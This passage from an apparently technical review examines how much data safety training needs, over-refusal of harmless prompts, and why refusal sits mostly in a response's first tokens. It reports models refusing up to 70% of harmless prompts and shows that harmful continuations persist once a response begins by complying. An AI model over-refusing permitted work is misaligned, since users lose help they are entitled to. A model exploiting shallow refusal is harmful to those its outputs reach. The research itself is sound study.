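| 500 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7% |

Training with 250 safety examples, just over 1% of the training data, produced 79% of the harm score improvement seen with 1,000. The first 50 examples had little effect, the steepest gains came between 100 and 150, and returns diminished after that. Over-refusal kept growing as the harm score flattened out.

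Pham and colleagues compared four sets of 50 examples, each pairing either refusals or compliant answers with either harmful or harmless instructions. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most, while the helpfulness score stayed about the same across all four sets. This fits the idea that refusal gives an unusually clear training signal, although they did not measure the cause.

The starting model matters at least as much as the examples. After training with 100 random safety examples, the base version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80, while Meta's instruction-tuned version had 0.83. The tuned version had already been through safety training, so the examples mostly had to preserve or restore existing behavior. Many of the most striking claims about data efficiency concern models that had already been trained for safety.

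*SafeGrad* (Yi et al.) fine-tuned an already safe 4-billion-parameter model on user data that was 10% harmful, and tried to preserve its safety with a few trusted examples. With 20 of them, 3.5% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe, and using 200 brought no further benefit. But the method trains the model to reproduce the original model's full next-token probabilities on the trusted examples, which gives it far more information than 20 sample responses would. With ordinary imitation, 10 examples left 31.5% of responses unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the SafeGrad method, and it took at least 100 to get similar results. Because the model had already been trained to be safe, these results are weak evidence of how many examples a model would need to learn safety in the first place.

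These teams all trained by imitation or something close to it, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used DPO. They collected about 2,900 dangerous requests and rewrote them in 20 styles of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each preference pair contained a safe response from another model and an unsafe one from the model being trained. They tested the models on topics and jailbreak styles not used in training.

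Three of the four models made most of their safety gains within the first 2,000 preference pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data, so safety training does not always plateau early. Model family mattered more than size during this training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needed only 1,000 pairs to become safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. All four models were finished assistants that their developers had already trained with DPO.

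Over-refusal followed no single pattern either. On OR-Bench, refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three of the models, but in the 70-billion-parameter Llama they jumped after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% by about 4,000. In a separate experiment with much larger datasets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of ordinary OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones at 50,000 examples, while the large Qwen hardly changed even at 100,000. A threshold like 2,000 examples therefore applies only to particular models and datasets.

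DPO can also improve the usual training metrics without changing a model's behaviour at all. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one of them the pairs came from the model itself, and after 153 steps it preferred the refusal in nearly every training pair, with a margin of 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, that margin means that the odds of the refusal over the harmful response had grown by a factor of about 30,000. Evidently the refusals had started out so unlikely that even this was not enough. Im and Li's learning curves show training and test loss, so they too may not reflect changes in behaviour.

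### Why the rest of the training data matters

The formula behind Im and Li's priority levels suggests why safety data alone leads to over-refusal. Their update is the difference between two averages, so whatever all prompts have in common cancels out. If every training prompt calls for a refusal, there is no second average to subtract, and what all prompts share, including harmless ones, stays in the update.

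Suppose the hidden state of a harmful prompt is (3, 1) and that of a harmless prompt is (3, −1), where the first number represents what all prompts share and the second represents harmfulness. Training only on refusals of harmful prompts moves the model along (3, 1), which raises the refusal score by 10 for harmful prompts and by 8 for harmless ones. If half the examples are instead harmless prompts with helpful answers, the update is half the difference between the two states, (0, 1). The refusal score then falls by 1 for harmless prompts, as it should, but rises by only 1 for harmful ones, a tenth of the earlier gain. On this account, some of the speed of safety training comes from learning to refuse in general. Im and Li always used equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" statements, so they did not test the unbalanced case.

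Menezes and colleagues ran a partial test. After giving up on DPO, they trained their model to imitate 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and varied the share of general instruction data in the mix from 10% to 60%.

- With 10% general data, the model refused all the harmful test prompts and 32.4% of the harmless ones.
- With 40%, it refused 93.8% of the harmful prompts and 8.8% of the harmless ones.
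- With 60%, it again refused 93.8% of the harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless ones had gone back up to 11.8%, from 5.9% at 50%.

The large drop in over-refusal looks real, but smaller differences do not mean much because each mixture was run only once and tested on only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The rise from 5.9% to 11.8%, for example, is a difference of two prompts. The amounts of refusal and helpful data stayed fixed, so increasing the share of general data also increased the total amount of training data, from about 2,000 examples to 4,500. Still, results from an earlier version of the model are consistent with the drop. That version, trained with about 11% general data, refused half of the harmless prompts. In a larger test, the final version, trained with 48% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

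Li and colleagues compared three datasets of very different sizes. Theirs has 2,400 examples, half of them safety examples and half harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The two larger datasets are TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only safety data, and WildJailbreak, which contains both kinds. The researchers also tested a random subset of 2,400 examples from each of the larger datasets. The figures below are averages over several benchmarks for a version of Llama 3.1.

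| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, subset | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, subset | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Li and colleagues' dataset | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |

In both models, the kind of data made more difference than the amount. In the first, eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data changed almost nothing, while a hundred times as much WildJailbreak data improved safety and reduced over-refusal, so more safety training need not increase refusals of harmless prompts. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B, the extra WildJailbreak data again reduced over-refusal but left safety unchanged, and the extra TRIDENT-Edge data improved safety a little but increased over-refusal.

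Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend against adding safe requests to the safety data. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama they trained on unsafe requests alone over-refuses, which is the problem that adding safe requests is meant to prevent.

More safety data can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples at random from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two widely used public datasets. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning.

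| Model | No safety data | With BeaverTails | With Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of BeaverTails data in the mathematics task, safety got even worse. They attribute this to noisy examples, which is consistent with an earlier result from Pham and colleagues, who took harmful exchanges from BeaverTails and replaced the responses with refusals. The new examples protected a model better than random pairs labelled safe.

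Bad responses may not be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues also tried Pham and colleagues' selection method, which keeps only refusals and balances them across types of harm. With BeaverTails, it still left Llama 3 at 27.9%, worse than with no safety data. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which selects examples where the model's current response is furthest from a refusal, brought the figure down to 13.7%. Either the filter let many bad examples through, or refusals that the model did not need took the place of useful ones. Both explanations count against the idea that a model will learn safety from almost any small sample.

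### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies shows that models learn harmlessness faster than helpfulness. That would require training on equal numbers of examples for each goal, with equally reliable labels, and plotting each score as a share of its eventual improvement. Im and Li compare personas with each other. Pham and colleagues vary the number of safety examples from 0 to 1,000 but always include 20,000 ordinary instructions, so their curve can't show any fast early gains in helpfulness. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measure general ability only to see whether safety training damages it. Menezes and colleagues vary the general data but measure only refusals for each mixture.

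The safety and helpfulness labels are not comparable either. In the DPO experiments, each safety pair contains a screened safe response and one that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. Helpfulness pairs often contain two decent answers that human raters disagree about. A model would probably learn pairs like the safety ones faster whatever their topic, because the contrast is larger and the labels are cleaner.

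Figures from different studies are hard to compare because they can mark different points on a learning curve. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues got most of their safety gains from 2,000 pairs, and they cite earlier work in which DPO for general preferences performed best with 5,000 to 10,000. The second figure is 2.5 to 5 times the first, but that gap could arise from comparing the point where most of the gains have arrived with the point of best performance. In the safety results of Pham and colleagues, most of the improvement had arrived by 250 examples, and the best score came at 1,000, four times as many.

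Helpfulness can also improve quickly when the examples are good. Li and colleagues cite *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a 65-billion-parameter base model perform strongly as an assistant. Pham and colleagues needed about the same number to bring the harm score to its lowest level.

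## Whether safety sits in the first words of a response more than helpfulness does

The first few words of a response usually determine whether it is a refusal. Once a model has written "I cannot", the rest is mostly explanation. A helpful answer, such as one about taxes, can still go wrong in its last line. Harmlessness training may therefore change mainly the start of a response, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment, while helpfulness training changes all of it.

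In this research, "shallow" can mean either early in the response or confined to the model's last layer, where the model turns its internal state into a choice of word. A change can be shallow in one sense but not the other.

### Refusals begin with the same few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

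Newer models' refusals are just as uniform. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected refusals from eight models and recorded the first token. It was "I" every time for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two smaller models, and about 87% of the time for the two oldest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most polite English refusals begin with "I", including those written by people.

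Qi and colleagues also tested whether the opening matters by giving base models the first words of a refusal and letting them continue. The table shows how often the responses were harmful for three of the five phrases the researchers tried.

| Start of the response | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
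| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across all five phrases, the rate fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. "I apologize" can still be followed by an answer, which may be why it worked less well than the longer phrase.

These figures give a rough idea of how much safety training could achieve by changing the opening alone. Suppose that the Llama base model began 96.1% of its responses with one of these phrases and otherwise behaved as before. Its harmfulness rate would be

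$$0.961 \times h + 0.039 \times 68.6\%$$

where $h$ is the rate after the phrase. With $h$ between 2.1% and 16.4%, the total is between 5% and 18%, so the opening could account for most of the improvement from 68.6%.

The opening words would not account for the whole difference between the two models. When Qi and colleagues supplied the same phrases to Llama-2-7B-Chat, none of its responses were harmful. Both models started from the same words, so the remaining difference of 2 to 16 points must come from what training did to the later tokens.

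The reverse also holds: refusal often fails once a response has begun in some other way.

### Where training changed the predictions

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model at each token of harmful answers written by another model. At position 20, for instance, they gave both models the harmful request and the first 19 tokens of the answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Far into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as its base model.

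Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful prompts, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

But a divergence of 0.5 is not negligible. In the two-word example from the first section, a shift from 90/10 odds to 50/50 gave a divergence of 0.51. Later tokens also far outnumber early ones. If the divergence were 1.8 for each of the first five tokens of a 100-token response and 0.5 for each of the rest, the first five would contribute 9 to the total and the rest 47.5. So most of the total change could be in the later tokens, even though training changed each early token more.

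The divergence between a chat model and its base model also combines differences in safety, tone, formatting and punctuation into one figure, so it doesn't show which of them produces the early peak. To attribute the peak to safety, one would have to show that it is missing or smaller when the prompts are harmless.

### General training also changes the start most

The early peak also appears on ordinary prompts. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their assistant versions on 1,000 varied instructions by checking how the base model ranked each token of the assistant's response. With Llama 2, the base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The KL divergence again fell over the course of the response.

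The tokens that differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Facts came mostly at positions where the two models' predictions matched. In one example, the base model could give a fluent answer once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". This is the helpful counterpart of supplying "I cannot", because in both cases a few words lead the base model into behavior it had already learned in its original training.

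The assistant versions that Lin and colleagues studied had also learned to imitate example conversations, so their results don't isolate the effect of preference training. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three instruction-following models with versions trained further with DPO. The divergence was again highest at the start of the response and declined gradually.

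Training may have the most room to change the start of a response because the choice of how to begin is the most open. A model predicts later tokens with more confidence, at probabilities of up to 0.9, because the text so far narrows the options. For safety training in particular, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the gradients are also largest near the start.

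Shao and colleagues then changed the DPO loss so that the token at position $t$ counted with weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the hundredth token has about 13% of the weight of the first. Their models gained 5.9 to 8.8 points over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares responses to general requests. Giving more weight to early tokens therefore improved helpfulness, though part of the gain may have come from reducing DPO's tendency to reward longer responses.

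Bach and colleagues come closest to comparing harmful and ordinary prompts directly. At each position, they counted the tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the trained model.

| Position in the response | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the fifteenth token | 35 | 25 |

The count fell by similar amounts, 22% on harmful prompts and 17% on ordinary ones. The main difference was that harmful prompts had higher counts throughout. The comparison is rough because the two models came from slightly different versions of Llama, and only the harmful prompts came with openings designed to get around refusal. It is also unclear what the count measures. A high count can mean that training was incomplete, as Bach and colleagues interpret it, but it can equally mean that training changed a lot, since raising the probability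 of some tokens must lower that of others.

### One word can decide a refusal, but rarely an answer

Training may change the start of every kind of response, yet safety and helpfulness may still depend on that start to different degrees. Gu and colleagues in effect tested this by making models begin every response with one of their usual refusal openers, nearly always "I", and then letting them continue freely.

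This lowered the harmfulness of Vicuna-7B's responses to jailbreak prompts from 3.9 to 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over eight types of jailbreak.

The forced word made little difference on ordinary prompts. Llama 2's average quality score on general requests fell from 4.11 to 4.05 out of 5. Accuracy on 200 maths problems stayed the same in three of four models and fell by 1.5 points in the fourth. Coding scores fell by 2 to 9 points, even after the researchers removed the introductory sentences that the forced word had produced. Most models refused only a few more harmless prompts, although Gemma 2's refusals on XSTest rose from 12% to 20.8%.

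When a response begins with "I", the model refuses if the prompt is harmful and usually answers if it is not. The model is therefore still using information about the request, and "I" alone does not make it refuse.

This is the clearest sign so far of a real difference between safety and helpfulness, but the test is biased towards finding one. Refusals often begin with "I", and starting with that word does no harm to most answers. A fairer test would also force openings that are bad for helpfulness, such as a confident wrong answer to a maths problem, which would probably do much more damage.

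### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) studied the other kind of shallowness in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze all of a base model except the output layer, which they trained to reproduce the finished assistant's next-token probabilities. The frozen layers still process the prompt exactly as they do in the base model, so anything the modified model gains must come from changing the final step from internal state to word.

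The tests covered maths problems, toxic language, harmful requests and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, an answer counted if it was both true and informative.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Toxicity score | Harmful responses | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| With new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
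| Finished assistant | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| With new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| Finished assistant | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.4% | 0.86 | 92% | 33% |
| With new output layer | 27.7% | 0.00 | 12% | 64% |
| Finished assistant | 44.0% | 0.00 | 6% | 75% |

For the two Llama models, the new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but on average only 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness.

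In one maths response, the modified model set out the steps for totalling a bakery bill just as the assistant did and correctly worked out the three amounts as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then added them up to \$894 instead of \$694. The new layer had taught it to present a calculation, which helped, but the addition itself depends on the frozen layers.

The base model and the assistant differed most over roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer removed nearly all of that difference, but it was much less successful later in the response. The early changes were therefore largely shallow both in the response and in the model, and whatever required deeper changes to the model came later.

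Prompting without any training gave a similar contrast. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lin and colleagues' prompt, which shows a base model three example responses, reduced the 7B Llama's rate of harmful responses from 66% to 7%, which is 89% of the safety improvement. The same prompt gave 6% of the improvement in maths and 21% of the improvement in truthfulness.

However, light methods do not automatically make a model safe. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model on the *LIMA* examples, harmful responses rose to 84%. A model may need to learn very little to refuse, but its training has to cover refusal.

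### Does the result survive a safety score of zero?

The Llama results can't show any difference in safety between the modified model and the finished assistant, because both scored 0% on harmful responses. The test had only 100 harmful prompts, and a model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. The measure is also lenient, since it counts a response as harmful only if the judge gives it the maximum score of 5.

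The Mistral results do not have this problem, because even the finished assistant gave some harmful responses. The new output layer recovered 93% of the safety improvement, compared with 74% for truthfulness and 25% for maths. The order is the same as for Llama, so the zero scores do not explain it. The 93% is imprecise because it is based on a difference of 12 against 6 harmful responses, but the gap between safety and maths is too large for that imprecision to explain.

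A more serious problem is that maths is a poor stand-in for helpfulness. A single wrong digit makes a maths answer wrong, however well the model explains it. People and judges who compare general responses also reward structure, tone and completeness, and the new output layer learned largely these qualities. If Chen and colleagues had measured win rates on everyday requests, the modified model might have recovered much more than 58% of the improvement. The experiment shows that refusal needs less from the deeper layers than arithmetic does, but it doesn't show whether refusal also needs less than the kind of helpfulness that preference data usually measures.

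The harmful prompts may also have been unusually easy. The researchers trained the output layer on 421 harmful questions from the same dataset as the 100 test questions. The maths training and test questions also shared a dataset, but each maths problem needs its own calculation, while one stock refusal fits nearly any harmful question.

### Training on the first part of each response

*Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring helpfulness as people judge it. The researchers cut off both responses in each preference pair after a fixed share of their length and trained small reward models on what was left. A reward model trained on full responses from Skywork, a general dataset, correctly ranked 75.85% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. One trained on only the first 40% of each response correctly ranked 76.35%.

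They also trained separate reward models on pairs of responses labelled for particular qualities. The helpfulness model's accuracy was 89% with full responses, 90% with the first 40% of each response, 82% with the first 20%, and 73% with the first 10%. Guessing would give 50%. Much of what makes one response more helpful than another therefore appears early, so early concentration is not unique to safety.

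Experiments with human-written pairs gave similar results, so the pattern is not just a product of how language models write. Response length could explain part of it, though. Cutting both responses to 40% of their length leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model that has learned to score longer responses higher could still favor it without the rest of the text.

The improvement in the Skywork average came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% with the first 40%. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat and from 82.2% to 79.5% on safety. A simple average of RewardBench's four categories would have fallen slightly, from 75.9% to 75.2%.

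The results by category allow a rough comparison of safety and helpfulness. If safety depends more on the first words of a response, cutting the training responses very short should hurt safety less than chat.

| Training data | Chat, full responses | Chat, first 25% | Safety, full responses | Safety, first 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 80.7% | 59.8% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 79.5% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 67.6% |
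| RLHFlow | 95.5% | 82.9% | 67.3% | 60.8% |
| SHP (written by people) | 82.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.9% |

The Skywork results fit the prediction very well, and safety lost fewer points than chat in three of the four datasets. But point losses are hard to compare when one score starts at 95.5% and another at 67.3%, which is much closer to guessing. Safety kept a larger share of its accuracy above 50% than chat did with Skywork and SHP, but a smaller share with the other two datasets, so the comparison gives no consistent answer.

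A reward model only has to recognise the better response, but a language model has to write it. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on shortened Skywork responses and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.45% |
| Full responses | 24.90% |
| First 50% | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
| First 33% | 23.51% |
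| First 25% | 21.13% |

Training on the first 40% of each response produced practically the whole improvement in helpfulness, but training on the first 25% produced none, so the opening words alone cannot have been enough to teach the model to be more helpful. In a 400-token response, the first 40% is 160 tokens, far more than the handful that settle a refusal. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the improvements were small and a model trained without the ends of responses may learn unwanted behavior that cancels them out.

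*Shallow Preference Signals* does not include a matching experiment in which a model learns safety from shortened pairs. Such an experiment would test fairly directly whether safety is concentrated earlier in a response than helpfulness is. Judging by how a base model responds when its answer is started with "I cannot", the first few tokens would probably teach much of the safety behavior, at least if most pairs set a refusal against an answer.

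### Training can move the change further in

If the early peak were a property of harmlessness itself, it should appear however a model learns to be safe, but it doesn't.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models with DPO on safety pairs, either in random order or in three stages from easy to hard, using the same pairs and loss formula. After each stage, they replaced the frozen model that DPO uses for comparison with a copy of the current model. The staged training extended the effect beyond the first few tokens, and the harmful response rate on unfamiliar prompts was on average 13.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO. Qi and colleagues also extended the effect to later tokens, by training models to return to a refusal partway through a harmful response.

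Other methods change what the model does before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to comply. The divergence between versions with and without safety training ran through the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones.

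This suggests that divergence peaks early in ordinary models because their first words usually determine whether they refuse or answer, so safety training has its main effect there. But the studies don't include equivalent experiments for helpfulness. High divergence late in a response could also come from a new style of reasoning, so it isn't necessarily a sign of safety.

### What the model still registers later on

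Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found good evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that when a model keeps writing a harmful answer, it still represents the harm internally but doesn't act on it.

They took harmful and harmless responses and stopped every 25 tokens to insert the markers that normally start a chat model's turn. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at those markers to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. It was more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models. The same kind of classifier did much worse when it used the internal state at the last ordinary token of the response. The information was present in the model, but it was much easier to read at the markers, where the model normally begins either to refuse or to comply.

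The classifier's near-perfect accuracy could partly reflect writing style, because the harmful training responses all came from one modified GPT model, while the harmless ones came from two public datasets. Two further results make it unlikely that the classifier learned only to recognise the GPT model's style. It also caught harmful responses that the tested models had written themselves in reply to adversarial prompts, reducing the share that got through from over 50% to 2% for Gemma 2 9B. And it flagged only 0.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

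Inserting the markers also changed what the models wrote, without any classifier. Five hundred tokens into a harmful response, Gemma 2 9B turned to a refusal in at most 1.3% of cases without the markers, across four sets of requests. With them, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases. The markers in effect give the model a new first word to write, so this experiment shows both that the habit of refusing is tied to the start of a turn and that the model can still assess the harm when it is returned to that point. However, detectable harm does not always lead to refusal. In a DeepSeek model, the classifier detected harm almost perfectly, but the markers were less effective at bringing back refusals.

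In models that reason before answering, refusal can be predicted before the first word of the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear classifiers on the internal states of four such models at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers given only the token, without the internal state, did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

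Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the models finish from there several times. The outcomes were about as consistent as if 19 out of 20 had agreed. Switching reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. For these models, the first words of the response mostly reflect a choice that was already largely predictable from the prompt.

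Safety training is therefore shallow mainly in its effect on behaviour. It ties refusal to the start of a turn, and a model that gets past that point without refusing tends to keep complying. Yet part of the model's knowledge that a request or response is harmful is already there when it finishes reading the prompt, and that knowledge remains available hundreds of tokens later. Helpfulness follows a similar pattern up to a point, since general training also changes mostly the style and the opening while drawing on knowledge the base model already had. But helpfulness depends more on later tokens, because a good opening doesn't ensure that the rest of the answer is right, for example that a bakery bill is added up correctly.

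This difference depends on treating harmlessness as refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that finding refusal in a few components of a model does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. A response that explains how a toxin affects the body but leaves out how to make it has to stay safe in every sentence, and its first words do little to determine whether it is safe. The experiments on openings and output layers mostly tested requests that a model can decline, so they provide little evidence about how deep safety goes in responses like this one.

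## Why the training signal fades once a refusal has begun

Reinforcement learning scores a whole response, and DPO compares two whole responses, yet both make a model safer mainly by changing how its responses begin. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains this mathematically. A token receives a training signal only to the extent that the choice of that token still affects how harmful the response turns out to be, and after "I cannot" the remaining choices have little effect. Nothing in the proof is specific to harm, so one can do the same calculation for helpfulness and see where the two goals differ.

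### How each token changes the expected harm

Young assumes a fixed function that gives each finished response a harm score between 0 and 1. The training objective is the reinforcement learning objective from the first section, with harm as a negative reward.

After $t$ tokens, the expected harm is the average score over all the ways the model might finish the response:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

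Suppose a model answers a harmful request half the time, and its first token determines whether it answers or refuses. Every answer has a harm score of 1 and every refusal has a score of 0. Before the first token, the expected harm is $h_0 = 0.5$. It rises to 1 if the model writes "Sure" and falls to 0 if it writes "Sorry", and later tokens don't change it.

The change at each token is $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. These changes average out to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average over the possible next tokens. Young therefore looks at their squared size, which she or he could have called variance but names the harm information:

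$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big]$$

In the example, $I_1 = 0.5^2 = 0.25$ and all later values are 0. Over a whole response, the values add up to the variance of the harm score, so each $I_t$ is the part of the uncertainty about harm that token $t$ removes.

### Why later tokens drop out of the gradient

The gradient of the expected harm is the average of the harm score times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The harm score is $h_0$ plus the sum of the token-by-token changes $\Delta_s$, and the log-probability is also a sum over tokens, so expanding the product pairs every change with the gradient of every token's log-probability.

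Young shows that only pairs at the same position survive. Changes before position $t$ have already happened when the model picks token $t$, so they can't depend on its choice. Changes after position $t$ average to zero whichever token it picks. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

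The covariance measures how the expected harm following each possible next token varies with how much a change in the parameters would raise that token's probability. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

The harm horizon is the last position at which the expected harm can still change. In the example, it is the first token. Young proves that every position beyond the horizon contributes exactly zero. For less clear-cut cases, there is an upper limit on the contribution $G_t$ of position $t$:

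$$\|G_t\| \le \sqrt{\bar F\, I_t}$$

Here $\bar F$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the token probabilities. A position with a hundredth of the harm information can contribute at most a tenth as much.

The exact solution from the first section leads to the same conclusion without using gradients. The ideal model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward. If the first few tokens determine the reward, all responses that share those tokens get the same factor, so the ideal model keeps the base model's probabilities for the rest of the response. DPO has the same ideal solution. With such a reward, neither more data nor longer training would make the ideal model safer beyond the first few tokens.

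In real refusals, the training signal fades over several words rather than stopping at a sharp horizon. If a response is scored only as harmful or not, the remaining variance in the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful response given the words so far. At the rates Qi and colleagues measured for the Llama 2 base model, this variance is about 0.12 after "I apologize" and 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot". The few words after "I apologize" therefore still matter a good deal, but little signal is left after "but I cannot".

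### The same calculation for helpfulness

Young analyses only harm, so this example is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose a helpful response has ten independent steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and the helpfulness score is the share of correct steps. Each step then moves the expected score up or down by 0.05, so its information value is 0.0025.

A second kind of helpfulness score is all or nothing, as in a maths problem where one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The last row of the table assumes the model gets each of the ten steps right 90% of the time.

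| Score | Information $I_t$ | Upper limit, proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, settled by the first token | 0.25 once, then 0 | 0.5 once |
| Share of ten steps done right | 0.0025 at every step | 0.05 ten times |
| All ten steps must be right | rises from 0.013 to 0.035 | rises from 0.12 to 0.19 |

The limit for the refusal token is ten times the limit for any one of the ten steps in the second row, but the total signal for helpfulness is not necessarily weaker. If all ten steps depend on the same skill, their gradients can point in the same direction and add up to 0.5, the same as for refusal. If the steps have nothing in common and their gradients are perpendicular, the combined limit is only about 0.16. Helpfulness is probably in between, since answering a tax question and writing a poem share some skills but not others.

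In the last row, the signal is strongest at the end, because the score of a response that has been right for nine steps depends entirely on the tenth. Training therefore concentrates on the part of the response that settles the score, and yes/no scoring doesn't by itself make that the opening words.

By the same logic, safety training isn't necessarily shallow for every request. In a partial answer, like the explanation of a toxin in the previous section, the harm horizon is near the end of the answer, so the theory predicts a training signal throughout.

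### Refusal training switches itself off

The training signal fades as training succeeds. When the model in the first example complies with only 1% of harmful requests, $I_1$ is $0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 0.01, and the upper limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient can fall even faster. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of complying, the gradient for that parameter is exactly $p(1-p)$, which drops from 0.25 to about 0.01, a factor of about 25.

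The training signal for helpfulness would fade in the same way if the model got 99% of the steps right, but no single habit makes it that accurate, as a stock refusal does for harmful requests.

As the model gets better at refusing in its first words, it also learns less about how to return to a refusal after it has started to comply. Suppose that a model which has started to comply still has a 20% chance of turning back to a refusal, and that one parameter sets the log-odds of turning back. The gradient for that parameter is the probability of starting to comply times $0.8 \times 0.2$. It is 0.08 when the model starts to comply half the time, but only 0.0016 when it does so 1% of the time.

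Qi and colleagues had suggested this informally in 2024. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning during reinforcement learning, so the reward rarely penalises the text that would follow one. Imitation training has the same gap because people who write example responses don't naturally start with harmful instructions and then refuse.

### What changes beyond the horizon

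Young's result that late tokens get zero update holds on average. In practice, the algorithm assigns each sampled response's reward to all its tokens, so late tokens do get updates, but these cancel out over many samples.

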